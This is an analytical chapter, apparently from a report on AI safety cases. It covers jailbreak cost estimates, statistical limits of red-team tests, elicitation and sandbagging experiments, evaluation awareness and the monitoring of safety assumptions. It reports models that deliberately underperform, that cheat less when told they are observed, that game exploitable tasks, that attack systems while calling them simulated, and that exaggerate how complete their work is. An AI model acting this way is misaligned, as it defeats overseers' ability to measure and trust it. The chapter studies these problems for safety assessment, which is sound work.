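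Money is another possible unit. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for leading models. The team, who work for or with the research organisation FAR.AI, tested 1,000 random combinations of mostly public techniques and 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

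| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

These prices can be compared with the budget in a description of the attacker. The invented novice in the earlier rewritten assumption had $500, enough for either of the first two models. Clymer and colleagues' lone wolf can have almost $30,000, so even a cost of $14,200 would not rule out that attacker, though that figure is only a minimum and the real cost might be far higher.

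The headline prices also combine very different areas. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so for biology those two models have the same $14,200 minimum as the others. The $58 figure would mislead anyone writing a safety case about biological weapons.

Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so their prices are more useful as a ranking than as an estimate of what a particular criminal would pay. They also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which were so effective in Nasr and colleagues' study. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that people have since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing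 before the model's launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones. These findings are consistent with the $14,200 minimum, but they show that "no jailbreaks found" would have been a misleading summary of the model's security.

Nasr and colleagues would object to cost as a measure of security. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day of ordinary computing is not secure in the way good encryption is, and they chose to test whether each defence could be broken instead of how hard it was to break. This is the right standard for a bank or a government that needs to keep a secret for decades. A misuse safety case usually needs less, because a delay of several months might deter most novices. But the objection does identify a weakness in cost figures. Cryptographers can increase the work an attacker must do by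 a known amount by choosing a longer key. Nobody has a comparable way to guarantee how much work it takes to defeat an AI safeguard, and one new tool may reduce that work to almost nothing.

Sharing has a similar effect, because only the first person to find a universal jailbreak has to pay the full cost of finding it. Anyone who learns of it can then use it for almost nothing. Clymer and colleagues note that the discoverer might publish it without wishing to cause harm. If 10,000 enthusiasts split a cost of $14,200, each would pay $1.42. A developer should therefore compare the estimated cost of finding a new jailbreak with the combined effort of everyone looking for one, and the estimated cost of using a known jailbreak with a single attacker's budget.

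### What a clean test rules out

Sometimes a red team makes many attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound can sound more reassuring than it is, because real attackers may make many more attempts than the testers did.

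| Attempts with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 real attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99.996% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

After 300 attempts without a success, the developer still can't rule out a success rate at which 1,000 attackers would almost surely include a successful one. The true rate may be much lower, but the test doesn't show that. Timm and colleagues use the same rule to calculate their minimum cost, which is why it is $14,200 for both models that withstood the attacks. The figure depends on how much FAR.AI tested, and would have been higher if a longer test of the same safeguards had also produced no successful attacks.

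The rule also works for hours, if discoveries arrive at a steady rate. One success in 3,700 hours suggests an average of about 3,700 hours per discovery, but the 95% lower bound is about 780 hours. At one discovery per 780 hours, 1,000 people who each spent an hour on the problem would have about a 72% chance of at least one success among them.

Grading mistakes weaken the bound further. Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human labels on 600 answers and found that it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If a grader with that miss rate finds no jailbreaks in 300 attempts, the result is only as strong as about 229 perfectly graded attempts with no jailbreaks, which raises the bound from 1% to about 1.3%.

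A bigger problem is that attempts by the same tester are not independent. A tester who fails with one idea will probably fail with similar ones, so later attempts add less information. Suppose ten testers make 30 attempts each, and the correlation between one tester's attempts is 0.2. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 300 attempts are then equivalent to about 44 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 7%.

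An attacker who searches breaks the assumption in a more damaging way, because they can learn from each failure. If exactly one of 10,000 possible approaches works, a tester who tries 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding it. An attacker who could rule out half of the remaining approaches after each failure would need at most 14 attempts. Failures against real safeguards rarely reveal so much, but experience can have a similar effect. In FAR.AI's test of Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. The success rate of random attempts therefore doesn't set an upper limit on a skilled attacker's success rate, however many random attempts a developer makes.

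In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from failed attempts. A model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses once might still work one time in a million. They estimate the probability that each request works, even when every answer they see is a refusal. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests.

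Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability level exceeded by only one request in *n*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that −ln(−ln *Q*(*n*)) rises roughly linearly with ln *n*. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest values in their test and extend it to larger *n*.

Suppose the worst request in 100 works one time in a million and the worst in 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm of the success rate has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst request in 10,000 should work about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. A test that sent each of 1,000 requests once would almost certainly find no failures, but the trend suggests that a larger deployment will have them.

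In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time. Across all the researchers' settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. This accuracy is useful for an event nobody has yet seen, but a developer that needs a conservative estimate should add a margin.

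The forecasts assume that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that attackers don't adapt. Real attackers who change their approach after each refusal change that distribution. The method can therefore refute a premise more easily than it can support one. The safeguards are inadequate if the forecast is too high even for ordinary, non-adaptive attempts, but if it is low, the developer still has to find out what determined attackers could do.

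### Planting weaknesses to test the testers

Hiring records, pay and clean results are indirect evidence of a red team's competence. A developer could test it directly by planting weaknesses and counting how many the team finds. Software engineers use a similar technique, called error seeding, to estimate how many bugs their testers miss.

The test could work as follows:

1. A separate group makes 50 copies of the safeguarded system and plants one weakness in each of 40. The copies protect harmless information that stands in for the dangerous kind, and stay off any public service.
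2. Outside testers of known skill attack the 40 altered copies, and the group sorts the weaknesses into four grades according to how long they took to find.
3. The red team receives all 50 copies in random order. It has its usual pay, tools and hours, and does not know how many copies have a planted weakness.
4. The developer records which weaknesses the team finds and how long each takes.

The results below are invented to show how the developer could use them. The last column assumes that the real system had a 50% chance of having a weakness of that grade before any testing, and that the red team then tested it and found nothing.

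| Grade | Time the outside testers needed | Planted weaknesses the red team found | Chance that the real system has such a weakness after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 1 hour | 9 of 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 1 to 10 hours | 6 of 10 | 29% |
| 3 | 10 to 100 hours | 2 of 10 | 44% |
| 4 | over 100 hours | 0 of 10 | 50% |

For grade 2, for example, the team would miss a real weakness 40% of the time, so the chance that one exists even though the team found none is 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or 29%. The team's clean result is good evidence that there are no easy weaknesses, but no evidence about the hardest ones. A developer whose safety case depends on keeping out attackers for 100 hours would need a better team or a weaker claim. Ten weaknesses per grade is a small sample, so a team that finds none of ten might still find up to about a quarter of such weaknesses in the long run.

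If the team reports a success on a copy without a planted weakness, the team has either found a real weakness that nobody knew about or the graders have made a mistake, and the developer needs to know which.

The premise compares the red team with attackers, so the best version of the test would give the same copies to people who fit the attacker description. If a group of novices finds grade 2 weaknesses that the professionals miss, the claim that the team is at least as capable as attackers is false for that kind of weakness. The developer should decide in advance how many such misses would refute the claim.

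Choosing the weaknesses is the hardest part. If the people who plant them think like the red team, both groups will overlook the same possibilities, and the score will be too high. One remedy is to use weaknesses that real attackers or independent researchers found in the developer's earlier products and that have since been fixed. These are a fairer sample of what the team faces. But testers may have read about them, and AI models helping the testers may have learned about them in training. The developer would have to leave out the well-known ones or alter them enough that recognizing them doesn't help.

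Even a perfect score would not show that the team can find a kind of weakness nobody has thought of. Nor would it show how many attackers there are, whether they will break the law, or what tools they will have next year. Planted weaknesses can also be easier to find than natural ones, because testers who know about the exercise have reason to expect them. Mixing the copies into the team's ordinary work would reduce that effect.

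The developer should repeat the exercise with new weaknesses whenever the team's members or tools change. If the team finds every weakness, the set was too easy to show how much better the team is than real attackers, and the next set should include weaknesses that are harder to find.

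## Testing the assumed ceiling on a model's capabilities

Testers can miss a model's abilities, just as a red team can miss a weakness by searching badly. A developer making an inability argument has to show that the model's capability is below the level the harm requires, but it can observe only test scores. A model that passes a hard test without cheating or having memorised the answers has the ability, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers gave it poor instructions, or that the model held back.

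As in the earlier comparison of inability and control arguments, let *c* be the model's real capability and *h* the capability that the harm requires. The measured score *m* is then roughly

*m* = min( *c* − *g* − *u*, *t* )

where *g* is ability that the testers failed to bring out, *u* is ability that the model held back, and *t* is the highest level the test can register. A developer who finds *m* < *h* has shown that *c* < *h* only if *g* and *u* are small. And if the model reaches *t*, the developer learns that *c* is at least *t*, but not how much higher it is.

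### Getting the best out of a model

The effort to reduce *g* is called elicitation. Testers usually start with prompting because it takes little effort. They clarify the instructions, add worked examples and let the model reason at length. They also have to deal with refusals, since a refused question earns no marks even if the model could have answered it correctly. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them. After the researchers trained it to stop refusing and to get better at biology, it scored above human experts.

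Developers often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports that the helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic also suspected that this version had worse scientific judgement than the released model, which made Anthropic modestly less confident in its conclusions. Removing refusals can apparently lower some scores while raising others.

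The next step is to add tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. Wallace and colleagues focused on browsing because OpenAI had previously found that it substantially improved scores on biology tests.

More computation doesn't always improve a model's results. In one of Anthropic's biology design tasks, models normally had two hours. In a second version, they had 24 hours, twice the text budget and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Earlier models improved on every measure except one, and Mythos 5.1 improved on all of them. Anthropic changed the time and the reports together, so it is unclear which mattered more. Wallace and colleagues instead had many copies of gpt-oss answer each question and took the most common answer, which made no difference on the two biology tests they tried.

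Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the task, is the most powerful step because it changes the model itself. It is also the most expensive, and outside testers need the weights or the developer's help to do it.

The tester's skill matters at every step. Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third scored it 0 out of 4. A developer that had hired only the third might have concluded that the model was useless for chemistry.

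Testers often stop when further effort no longer raises the score. This is reasonable, but the score may have levelled off because they ran out of ideas. OpenAI's result with many copies is evidence about that one technique and doesn't show that gpt-oss had reached its limit.

### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

A developer can measure its elicitation gap directly only if it already knows what the model can do. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues met this condition with "password-locked" models, which they trained to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers could measure a model's full ability with the password, then check how much of that ability they could recover without the password. A few good demonstrations of the task were often enough to recover the full ability.

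In 2025, Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. Prompting still recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so on a programming task.

In both studies, the researchers knew that there was something to find, which a developer testing its own model doesn't know. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at AISI that came closer to the developer's position. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. Each of these two had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test when given the password, to prove that it had the ability. The other three did not underperform on purpose but had distracting behaviors, such as switching languages.

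A second team of three or four people, the blue team, had to identify which of the five models were sandbagging. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging. That is one correct classification out of five, whereas tossing a coin would have got 2.5 right on average.

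In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, including the one the team had missed. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because the training sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging.

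Fine-tuning fully recovered the hidden capabilities, but detection of sandbagging stayed poor. Recovery matters more for an inability argument, because a developer that wants a ceiling can use the score after fine-tuning without knowing why it rose. If a model that was not sandbagging improves, that is also useful, because it means the first score was too low. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging.

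However, the remedy worked only when the demonstration came from the same test. Training on other tasks didn't recover the hidden ability, and neither did training the models not to refuse. A developer therefore needs at least one correct solution to the kind of task it is worried about, which may not exist for an attack that nobody has yet carried out. The tests also had clear right answers, unlike open-ended research.

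Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for its own reasons. The latter might resist the training, although it might be easier to catch if it wrote down its reasoning. The experiment was also small, and two correct out of five is compatible with a long-run success rate from about 5% to 85%.

A model could also hold back without intending to deceive. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the company would probably catch conscious sandbagging over time, but is less confident about underperformance from lack of motivation. Mowshowitz thinks models clearly underperform in this way to some extent, though probably not enough to be a serious problem yet.

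### Retraining a model as an attacker would

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, so a test of the released version is weak evidence of what an attacker could make it do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker can't build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. Excluding attackers who can doesn't weaken the test, because they wouldn't need gpt-oss.

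On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one and lower on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the "High" level in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

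The biology argument is that retrained gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, and that o3 is below High. It depends heavily on the judgement about o3. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the threshold lay somewhere between two systems it had released within a few months of each other.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also tested whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what attackers could already download. On most biology tests, another open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. They didn't retrain the other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This error is conservative because it overstates how much gpt-oss added.

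Another worry was that attackers could restore biology material that OpenAI had reduced in the training data. But o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without this reduction, did no better in biology. Attackers would therefore probably gain little from restoring the material, but the result also means that reducing it had done little to protect anyone.

OpenAI's worst-case estimate for gpt-oss is better evidence about a determined attacker than any test of refusals, and OpenAI probably had better training methods than most attackers. But the estimate was made with 2025 methods. People who downloaded gpt-oss can keep retraining it with newer methods, and OpenAI can't take the weights back.

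### When the model suspects a test

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The finding comes from the testing behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

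Suppose, pessimistically, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it thinks it might be in a test. If a developer runs 500 tests and sees no bad behaviour, the rule of three would normally put the rate of bad behaviour below 0.6%. But if the model was suspicious in 96% of the tests, only the other 20 show how it behaves when it isn't suspicious, and they put the rate of bad behaviour in that condition below only about 14%.

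The real effect is probably smaller, because a model can consider that it is being tested and then decide that it isn't, or behave the same way regardless. The 96% also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary use, because a model that was just as suspicious during real work couldn't use that suspicion to behave differently in tests.

Anthropic uses readouts of the model's internal activity to measure how often awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. A judge model found that this awareness had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic doesn't report in which direction or by how much the behaviour changed. Readers therefore can't correct the other results for this effect.

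*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models attempted a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

The result is tentative because it came from a couple of days' work, and peralice chose the wording change that had been most revealing in an earlier experiment. Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from the model guessing so. Still, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of peralice's other tempting tasks, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. A developer relying only on the tempting tasks would have overestimated the model's honesty.

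These findings are about models' choices rather than the capabilities that most inability claims concern. Suspicion lowers a model's score on a hacking test only if the model also holds back, and neither AISI's figure nor peralice's shows Mythos 5.2 doing that on capability tests. A developer can also fine-tune the model on a correct solution and see whether its score jumps.

Claims about covert ability, such as Claim 1 in Anthropic's August report, are more vulnerable to deliberate underperformance, because a model that wanted to seem harmless would have a reason to fail tests of how well it can hide things. Mowshowitz thinks evaluation awareness weakens the evidence much more if the model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case the safety argument most needs to rule out.

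Successes and bad behaviour remain good evidence whatever the model suspected. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the AISI test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people's systems. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thought it was in a simulation.

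### When the test is too easy

The strongest models increasingly score near the limit of what testers' tasks can measure. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on tasks timed by how long they take a person. The Decoder reported that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR said this was near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

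In June, METR (2026) tried 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 but couldn't use them to set an upper limit on the model's ability. For Mythos 5.1, in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests of its own. METR (2026) was uncertain about Mythos 5.2 but judged it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

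Anthropic has the same difficulty with its tests of whether a model can automate AI research. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of these tests, and the company didn't run them for Mythos 5.1. It instead used three kinds of evidence to decide whether the model had crossed its threshold, which is either replacing all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speeding up AI progress.

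The most important evidence came from daily use. Staff found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, ignored key instructions and repeated actions that weren't working. Because these weaknesses appeared in real work, they are better evidence than most tests can provide. But the staff were trying to get their work done, not to find the most the model could do, and an outsider can't tell from a list of weaknesses how close the model is to the threshold.

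Anthropic also places each model on an index that combines many benchmarks, and checks whether progress is faster than the trend. Mythos 5.1 scored about 162, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.2 to 169. Mowshowitz treats 1.5 points as roughly a month of progress, so by that measure the interval covers about seven months. A general index can miss a specialised improvement. Anthropic's internal Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, but on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

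Trends are also weaker evidence when a model is much more capable than the last one. In April, Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with earlier models when it assessed Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than those between previous releases.

The third kind of evidence is the speed of research. Anthropic said it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This measures the outcome the company is worried about, so it can't saturate the way a test can, but it comes late because the acceleration has to happen before anyone can measure it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November METR's estimate of the speedup was about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but the estimate is too close to the threshold to settle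 the question either way.

Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's decision on novel biological weapons but argues that, in both cases, Anthropic should say what higher score would have changed its decision. Without that threshold, a developer can always describe the latest score as a modest improvement on the previous one.

A saturated test can't support a ceiling on a model's capabilities, but it still has some use. It shows that the model has at least the tested ability, so it can refute an inability claim. If a later model suddenly did worse on the test, the developer would also have a reason to investigate whether that model was holding back.

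### Calculating a ceiling

When a test is hard enough, a developer can turn its result into a ceiling by applying a margin for each known source of error. This is easy when ability is measured by the length of task a model can complete, because each margin is then a multiplier. The figures here are invented.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Measured ability | 4 hours | after the best elicitation, the model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person this long |
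| Upper end of the 95% interval | 7 hours | the limited number of tasks |
| Elicitation margin | × 1.5 | on copies with a hidden ability, the testers' worst result was two-thirds of the true length |
| Margin for later tools | × 2 | an older model handled tasks twice as long with public tools that were six months newer |
| Ceiling for the next six months | 21 hours | 7 × 1.5 × 2 |

If the harm requires tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, the model is below that level by some margin. The developer can then make a refutable claim: until 30 June 2027, nobody using its service and publicly available tools will get the model to complete half of a fixed set of tasks that each take a skilled person more than 21 hours.

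The two margins partly overlap, because better tools may bring out some of the same ability that the testers missed. Multiplying them is therefore conservative if each is large enough. The elicitation margin is more doubtful. It comes from copies the developer trained to hide an ability, and if the model hides its ability better than those copies did, its true level could be well above 21 hours. Raising the margin from 1.5 to 2 wouldn't solve this, since nobody knows how large such a gap would be. The developer has to state as a separate assumption that the model hides no more of its ability than the copies did.

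The 50% success rate is also arbitrary. An attacker who can try many times may accept one success in ten. If the model completes one in ten tasks that are three times as long, the ceiling for that attacker is 63 hours, and the inability claim fails.

The calculation fails sooner for the strongest models. Applying the same margins to the upper end of METR's interval for Mythos Preview gives 55 × 1.5 × 2 = 165 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. That figure is uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to show where the model's ability ended. A developer in this position needs either harder tests before it can claim any ceiling or a control argument that doesn't depend on a ceiling this low.

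## Reviewing, monitoring and withdrawing assumptions

A developer's description of its attackers can be precise and properly tested and still be wrong six months after release, because attackers and models both improve. The invented 21-hour ceiling was based on the assumption that better public tools would at most double the model's ability in that time. Someone has to monitor whether the tools stay within that allowance and have the authority to act if they don't. Military planners and intelligence analysts worked on this problem long before AI companies did.

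### Deciding which assumptions to watch

A safety case has too many assumptions for anyone to watch them all closely. James Dewar and others at RAND developed a method for choosing which to watch, called *assumption-based planning*, for the US Army towards the end of the Cold War. The planner first lists the assumptions behind an existing plan. An assumption is *load-bearing* if its failure would force the organisation to change the plan significantly. It is *vulnerable* if some plausible event could make it false during the life of the plan. Planners concentrate on assumptions that are both.

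One premise in the worked example on misuse is that novices need at least about 13.5 extra weeks to get past the safeguards, and the red team needed 20. This premise is load-bearing, because the model exceeds its risk limit if novices need less time. It is also vulnerable, because one person could share a jailbreak with everyone else.

The same example assumes that a novice would need 40 weeks without the assistant. This assumption matters much less, and the developer does not need to revisit it. Even if novices could never succeed without the assistant, the uplift would rise only from 0.011 to 0.020, which is still under the limit of 0.03. If they could succeed in less than 40 weeks, the uplift would fall.

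For each assumption worth watching, the planner picks *signposts*, which are observable events that would show the assumption is failing. The planner also picks actions to take straight away. *Shaping actions* help keep the assumption true, and *hedging actions* prepare for its failure.

| Tool | Entry for "novices need at least 13.5 extra weeks" |
|---|---|
| Signposts | a monthly retest gives 16 weeks or less; someone posts a working universal jailbreak; a freely downloadable model overtakes the one the testers used |
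| Shaping actions | pay outsiders who report jailbreaks privately; make banned accounts harder to replace |
| Hedging actions | keep a stricter set of safeguards ready to switch on; agree in advance which subjects the assistant would stop discussing |

A successful attack would also show that the premise is false, but only after the harm has happened. The retest has to trigger at 16 weeks, well above 13.5, because repairs take time.

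### Premises that nobody wrote down

Planners can only monitor assumptions they have noticed. To find assumptions they have missed, US intelligence analysts use a *key assumptions check*, described in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009). They write down their current judgement and every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for it to hold. They then ask why each premise must be true, what could undermine it, and whether it was truer in the past than it is now.

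The primer's example is the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002. People commonly assumed that the sniper was a white man with military experience who acted alone and drove a white van. The killers were a man and a teenager, neither of them white, in a blue car. The assumption about military experience was right, because the man had served in the army, but most of the others were wrong. Investigators can find such errors more easily if they have rated each assumption separately. The assumption about the van, for instance, was based on witness reports in a region full of white vans.

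The same exercise on the 13.5-week premise turns up several others underneath it:

| Unstated premise | Reason to doubt it | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Novices are no faster than the testers | the testers had to work alone | have some novices attempt the same test |
| Novices do not share what they find | people publish jailbreaks for fun | add a separate claim about how soon a public jailbreak will appear |
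| The safeguards run on every route to the model | Anthropic's were missing from one route for eleven months | send harmless test requests down every route |
| Novices have only the tools that existed at the time of the test | tools improve | add an expiry date |

A checklist can catch problems that a discussion misses. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist of 19 questions about possible defeaters, covering faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, completeness and cognitive biases. One is whether the developer has allowed for changes in what threat actors can do, such as a sophisticated attacker having AI tools that nobody else knows about.

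For the 13.5-week premise, it is more useful to ask a less obvious question, whether a key term changes meaning partway through the argument, because "week" might. Suppose the testers' 20 weeks were full-time weeks of 40 hours, or 800 hours in total. A novice who works ten hours a week would then need 80 weeks, so for that person the estimate is very cautious. But an obsessive novice who works 60 hours a week would need 13.3 weeks, just under the limit. The developer should state the premise in hours and separately estimate how many hours a week novices work.

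Another question is whether the assumptions in different safety cases are compatible. The misuse argument rests on the assumption that nobody steals the model's weights, but the developer's security case may have left out the states most able to steal them.

Some of the questions are too vague to help. One is whether the developer has "acknowledged that some risks remain inherently unpredictable", and any developer can say yes without doing any work. The checklist would be stricter if developers had to cite evidence for each answer.

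Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how likely they are to be right, how much they would damage the argument and how much effort they would take to resolve. To estimate likelihood, they had 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts from 40 fields and revise their forecasts over several rounds. On 100 general forecasting questions, this panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website. It put the chance that cyber risks outpace a developer's monitoring at 71%, with a spread of about six percentage points between runs. The narrow spread shows that the method is consistent, but it is weak evidence that the answers are right, because 50 instances of one model probably share blind spots.

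### Calculating when an assumption expires

Suppose a developer has shown that a model, or an attacker, falls short of the dangerous level by a factor *M*₀, and the relevant capability doubles every *d* months. After *t* months the remaining margin is

*M*(*t*) = *M*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*d*)

It reaches 1, meaning no margin is left, at *t* = *d* × log₂ *M*₀. With a fourfold margin and a four-month doubling time, that happens after eight months.

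The developer can't wait eight months, though. If reviewing the evidence and repairing the safeguards takes five months, the review has to start at month 3, when the margin is 4 × 2^(−3/4), or about 2.4. Managers would have to commit to expensive repairs while every test still shows more than twice the margin needed, which is when somebody is most likely to argue for waiting.

If *L* is the time that review and repair take, the margin at the alarm is always 2^(*L*/*d*), whatever the starting margin was. A larger starting margin gives the developer more months before the alarm but does not lower the level at which it has to sound. The doubling time matters a great deal:

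| Capability doubles every | A fourfold margin lasts | Latest month for the alarm | Margin at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 7 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 8 months | 3 | 2.4 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 1 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 months | 5 months | 0 (release day) | 4.0 |
| 2 months | 4 months | one month before release | 5.7 |

In the last row, the developer should not have released the model with only a fourfold margin. Nobody knows the doubling time exactly, so a conservative developer would use the shortest plausible one.

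Capability also tends to jump when a company releases a new model. Suppose it doubles overnight in month 4 and again in month 8, and is otherwise flat. An alarm set at a margin of 2.4 does not go off until month 4, when the margin drops from 4 to 2. Repairs then finish in month 9, a month too late. A developer therefore needs a calendar date as well as a threshold, and should act on whichever comes first.

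An assumed ceiling on capability can become outdated within months, as a mathematics benchmark shows. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to a report that month by QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet. A developer that had allowed for a fourfold improvement in July 2025 would have set its ceiling at 20%. If the odds of solving a problem grew at a steady rate over those fourteen months, models passed 20% after a little over three months. This is a single, unusually fast-moving benchmark, so it is weak evidence of how quickly any particular dangerous ability grows. But a developer that wants to assume slower growth needs evidence from tests of that ability.

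The margin in the misuse example is only about 1.5 (20 / 13.5), much less than fourfold. If better tools halve the time attackers need every four months, the margin lasts about ten weeks. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case can fix a problem within a month, so the alarm has to be set to go off when the delay has fallen to about 16 weeks, the figure given in the list of signposts. An expiry date of 30 June 2027 would be more than four months too late for a test completed in early December 2026.

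Measurement error makes this harder. Suppose each monthly retest has a standard error of two weeks. If the true delay has fallen to 16 weeks, an alarm set at 16 will sound only half the time. To catch the fall 95% of the time, the developer would have to set the alarm at about 19.3 weeks. It would then sound in more than a third of the months when nothing had changed, and people stop responding to an alarm that is wrong that often. The developer would do better to measure more precisely, or to strengthen the safeguards until the margin is large enough for an alarm to catch real falls without frequent false alarms.

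### Finding people to argue against the case

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues accept this and propose splitting the work as a court does, with one side arguing that the system is safe and the other looking for gaps. The team that wrote the case first challenges its own argument, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not work on the case challenge it next, followed by outsiders. The developer revises the argument after each round.

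The comparison with a court slightly overstates the scrutiny an AI safety case receives. Unlike a prosecutor, an outside reviewer often has no judge to appeal to and no power to demand evidence.

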